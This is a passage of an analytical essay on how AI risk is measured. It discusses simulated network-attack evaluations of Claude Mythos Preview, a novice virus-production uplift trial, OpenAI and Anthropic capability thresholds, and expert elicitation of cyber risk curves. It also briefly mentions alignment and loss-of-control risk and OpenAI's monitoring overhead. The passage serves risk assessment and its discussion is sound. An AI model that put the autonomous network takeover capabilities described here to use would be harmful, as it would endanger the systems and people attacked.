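| 0 | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 3 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9 | 225 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 27 | 338 |

Expected harm rises whenever r exceeds the factor by which the failure rate falls. If the number of uses also doubled each year, total harm would triple each year instead of growing by 50%. Unlike the failure rate, expected harm has no upper limit, so the choice between them can also determine whether a metric is meek or mighty.

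Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview follows the same reasoning. In its risk report, Anthropic described the model as apparently its best-aligned release to date, but also as more capable than earlier models and used with more autonomy. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes the company's judgement that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats Anthropic's comparison with mountain guides: a careful expert may put clients in more danger than a careless novice. For instance, clients might follow the expert onto routes where a single slip is fatal.

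Anthropic's judgement is qualitative, and Fogelson and colleagues offer their formula as an illustration without estimating r. Harm per failure need not grow at a steady rate, since it could jump when a model crosses a capability threshold or level off if defences improve. Expected harm also gives a thousand small losses the same weight as one loss a thousand times larger. An insurer with many customers may accept that, but a government may not if the large loss would be irreversible.

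## Dangerous-capability tests: full completion, partial progress and cutoffs

The harm a single failure could cause depends partly on what a model can do when unrestrained. Evaluators test this by giving the model a dangerous task in a safe setting, such as a mock company network, often with some of its safeguards switched off. They can record only whether the model finished the task, or also how far it got. The two records can give very different impressions of the same attempts.

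### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3.

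The completion rate matters most to an attacker who gains nothing until he controls the whole network. But a government that tracked only completions would have had no warning of Mythos Preview's 30%, because every earlier model scored zero. If it had also tracked the number of steps completed, it would have seen that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway.

An average step count doesn't show how the steps are spread over the attempts. A model that stops after step 22 every time has the same average as one that finishes half of its attempts and stops after step 12 in the rest, but only the second ever takes over the network. Mythos Preview's results were also uneven. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's 16. This comparison understates Mythos Preview's progress a little, because it sets its seven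 worst attempts against all of Opus 4.6's. Still, most of the rise in the average came from the complete attempts.

We also can't work out the completion rate from the average number of steps without knowing how hard each step is. Under the earlier p^L rule, a model that passes each step with probability p finishes with probability p³² and completes p + p² + … + p³² steps on average before its first failure. An average of 16 steps would imply a 22% chance of finishing, and an average of 22 would imply 46%. The actual rates were 0% and 30%. Ten attempts are too few to reject this rule, but if the later steps were harder, we would expect lower completion rates than it predicts.

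Steps can differ in difficulty because the designers divided the attack into stages that make sense to people, not into equal amounts of work for an AI model. Getting past a step that stops most attempts is a bigger achievement than completing several easy steps before it, so the rise from 16 steps to 22 may not represent the same progress as a rise from 22 to 28. The institute's chart, which The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reproduces, also marks major milestones, with full takeover as the ninth. Evaluators could also time people on each step and report what share of the total time the model's completed steps represent, although human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty for AI.

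A model can also fail to finish a test for reasons other than lacking the skill the test is meant to measure. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The AI Security Institute points out that this does not show the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to cross first. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

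With so few attempts, the rise from 3 completions to 6 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37 by Fisher's exact test). Both measures also depend on the token budget. The institute allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, and models were still improving at that limit. Neither network had active defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. In a defended network, a single alarm could end the attack, so a model that sets off alarms might do worse than one that completes the same steps undetected.

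### Beginners in a laboratory

The choice between measuring full completion and partial progress also affects studies of whether AI helps people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production).

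| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Success on a typical task, from a pooled model | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The last row comes from a statistical model that combines the pass-or-fail results of all five tasks. Hong and colleagues added this model after seeing how few people had completed the core sequence. They also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, and in a model of how far people got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

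The main outcome doesn't establish whether AI helps beginners or holds them back. The completion rate was lower with AI, but only nine people completed the sequence, and one more in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of its level without AI or raising it 2.6-fold.

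The finer measures could mislead in the other direction. The interval around 1.42 includes no effect, and the researchers chose this analysis after the main one proved uninformative. The 21 steps are also much weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody reaches a later step without passing the earlier ones. Suppose 60 people in the AI group and 50 in the other group start a task, and 80% of those remaining in each group pass every step. The AI group will be ahead at every step, even though AI only helped people start. In the trial, people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

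The 1.42 ratio also does not apply equally to every task. Since 55% of the internet group completed cell culture, help could not have raised success on that task more than 1.8-fold, whereas it could raise a 5% success rate 20-fold. For the core sequence, the pooled model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so it would be wrong to cube 1.42 and conclude that AI makes people 2.9 times as likely to complete three tasks.

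Whether a participant succeeded also depended on where the researchers set the cutoff. After the trial ended, they lowered the virus yield required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because the materials they had supplied limited how much participants could produce. They made this change before they knew who had used AI, so they could not have picked the cutoff to favour one group. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate for newer models.

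### How developers turn evidence into levels

AI developers have to act on evidence like this, and they usually do so by sorting models into levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High level, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical level, for models that could create unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

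In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its model Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first Critical model.

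OpenAI reached this conclusion by judging several kinds of evidence together, so no single score marks the boundary of the level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, on which Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

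A level hides differences between the models within it. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI later rated its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language news report, gives scores on another test, ExploitGym: 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, 42.4% for Astra and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. The gap of about 10 points between GPT-5.6 Cyber and Astra crosses a level, while the gap of about 6 points between Astra and GPT-6 Cyber does not, even though the attacks a model can carry out may have changed just as much.

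Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also defines its thresholds in words. One covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Hong and colleagues' trial shows how hard this threshold is to apply. Even with the right tasks and models, an evaluator would have to decide whether a 1.4-fold improvement is significant help, and what to do when the true figure could be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62.

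Another of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, depends explicitly on functional form. Anthropic would consider it met if progress became twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. It defines doubled speed as two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year. This amounts to measuring progress by the logarithm of effective compute. On a linear scale, going from 1 to 9 is a gain of 8, so twice the gain would require only a 17-fold increase. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026 and acknowledges that it has been difficult to put into practice.

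Anthropic has also moved away from fixed levels for future models. In 2025 it noted that its capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete groups. Since February 2026 its policy has required a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, with the reasoning behind the assessment. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview probably posed more alignment-related risk than any earlier release, a comparison it could not have expressed with a list of levels.

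### Promises need a line, and warnings need a slope

The strongest reason for cutoffs is that a developer can promise in advance what it will do when a model reaches one. On a continuous scale, it can always argue against delaying a particular release because the new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Anthropic still uses a cutoff for some of its firmest commitments. It promises to delay development and release as needed if it develops a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

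Such a promise is only as clear as the test behind it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests. Outsiders therefore can't check how many systems count as "many". But tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger requires, so Anthropic stopped specifying its tests beforehand in 2024. Its policy instead calls for an argument based on the best current evidence, which is more flexible but harder for others to verify.

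A cutoff discards information, and chance errors can put models close to it on the wrong side. Suppose a framework requires extra precautions for any model that completes at least 25% of attempts at a simulated attack, and a model's true rate is 30%. The model would score below the cutoff 38% of the time in a test with 10 attempts, and 11% of the time with 100 attempts. The precautions are expensive enough for such errors to matter. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

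One remedy is to act before a model reaches the cutoff. Anthropic once planned a buffer, so that models would still be safe after a 6-fold increase in effective compute, but dropped the figure because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, 25 days before it concluded that it was. In the meantime, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. This approach still uses a cutoff, but uncertainty about whether a model has crossed it leads to precautions instead of delaying them.

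Graded scores can give earlier notice. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that success on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI warned at the time that future models could reach its High capability level, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

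This warning was useful, but a developer cannot work out from a rising score how much time is left. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The institute says it cannot tell from its evidence when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

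A graded test also gives no further warning once models approach its ceiling. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in the institute's set on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. Evaluators therefore need to have harder tests ready before models reach the ceiling of the current ones. A developer could, for example, start preparing safeguards when models complete half the steps of a simulated attack, and require the safeguards to be in place once any attempt succeeds.

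### Asking experts for the curve

A cutoff should ideally depend on how much a given score raises the risk of real harm. Nobody has data on enough real attacks to measure that relationship, so some researchers have asked experts to estimate it. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked about one stage of a criminal group's attack on a large company, the development and deployment of malicious software. Professional forecasters had already estimated a 25% chance of success at this stage without AI.

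The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges with the fastest human team's time recorded for each. For each task, experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest one its AI model could solve. The experts worked in two panels. After reading about a task, each expert wrote down an estimate, saw and discussed the others' estimates, and then revised their own. The table shows the average final estimates for four of the tasks, from the five experts who rated all four.

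| Fastest human team's time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models available at the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

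The two groups disagreed about the shape of the curve as well as its height. Group A's risk estimates rise steeply, level off between 42 and 123 minutes, and rise steeply again, while Group B's rise gently throughout. The flat stretch is partly due to an expert who thought the 123-minute task was more tedious than difficult and gave it a lower estimate than the 42-minute one. The time a task takes humans was therefore a doubtful horizontal axis even for the experts whose estimates formed the curve.

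The numbers reflected a disagreement about what the test measures. Experts in Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B replied that such challenges are isolated puzzles, whereas real malicious software involves many connected problems. More test results would not settle this, and Murray and colleagues recommend studies that directly measure how much AI helps people with each stage.

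Agreement within a group is weak evidence that its members were right, because they had seen each other's estimates. One expert in Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after the discussion. The study was also small, and the experts had only 15 minutes per task. The researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Others were unsure whether "can solve" meant once or reliably.

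The curve also covers only one factor in the risk. In the full scenario, expected damage per year is the product of the number of criminal groups, the attempts each makes per year, the chances of success at three successive stages, and the damage per successful attack. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at every stage, expected damage would rise 2.7-fold. If the groups also attacked twice as often, it would rise 5.5-fold. An expert could be right that AI helps only modestly at each stage and still greatly underestimate the total increase in expected damage.

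*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to models with tens of factors. For each factor, experts give a best guess and a range at five levels of AI capability, each represented by a benchmark task. They make two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, and are less rushed than in a two-hour workshop. However, multiplying many estimates can multiply their errors. If experts overestimate each of six factors by 50%, the product is about 11 times the true value. If their errors are typically that large but independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

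The method's developers point out that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement. For AI-assisted crime, though, expert judgement is hard to check, because nobody observes how often comparable criminals succeed with and without a particular model. The laboratory trial allows a rare check, though in a different field. Hong and colleagues report that specialists and forecasters with strong track records had predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The trial was too small to rule out the predicted ratio of about 2.3, but the forecast of 27% was clearly too high. The forecasters also overestimated success without AI, so part of their error was underestimating how hard the work is for beginners. An estimate of the risk from AI starts from a baseline of this kind, and if the baseline is double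 what it should be, the estimated risk will be too, whatever the shape of the curve.
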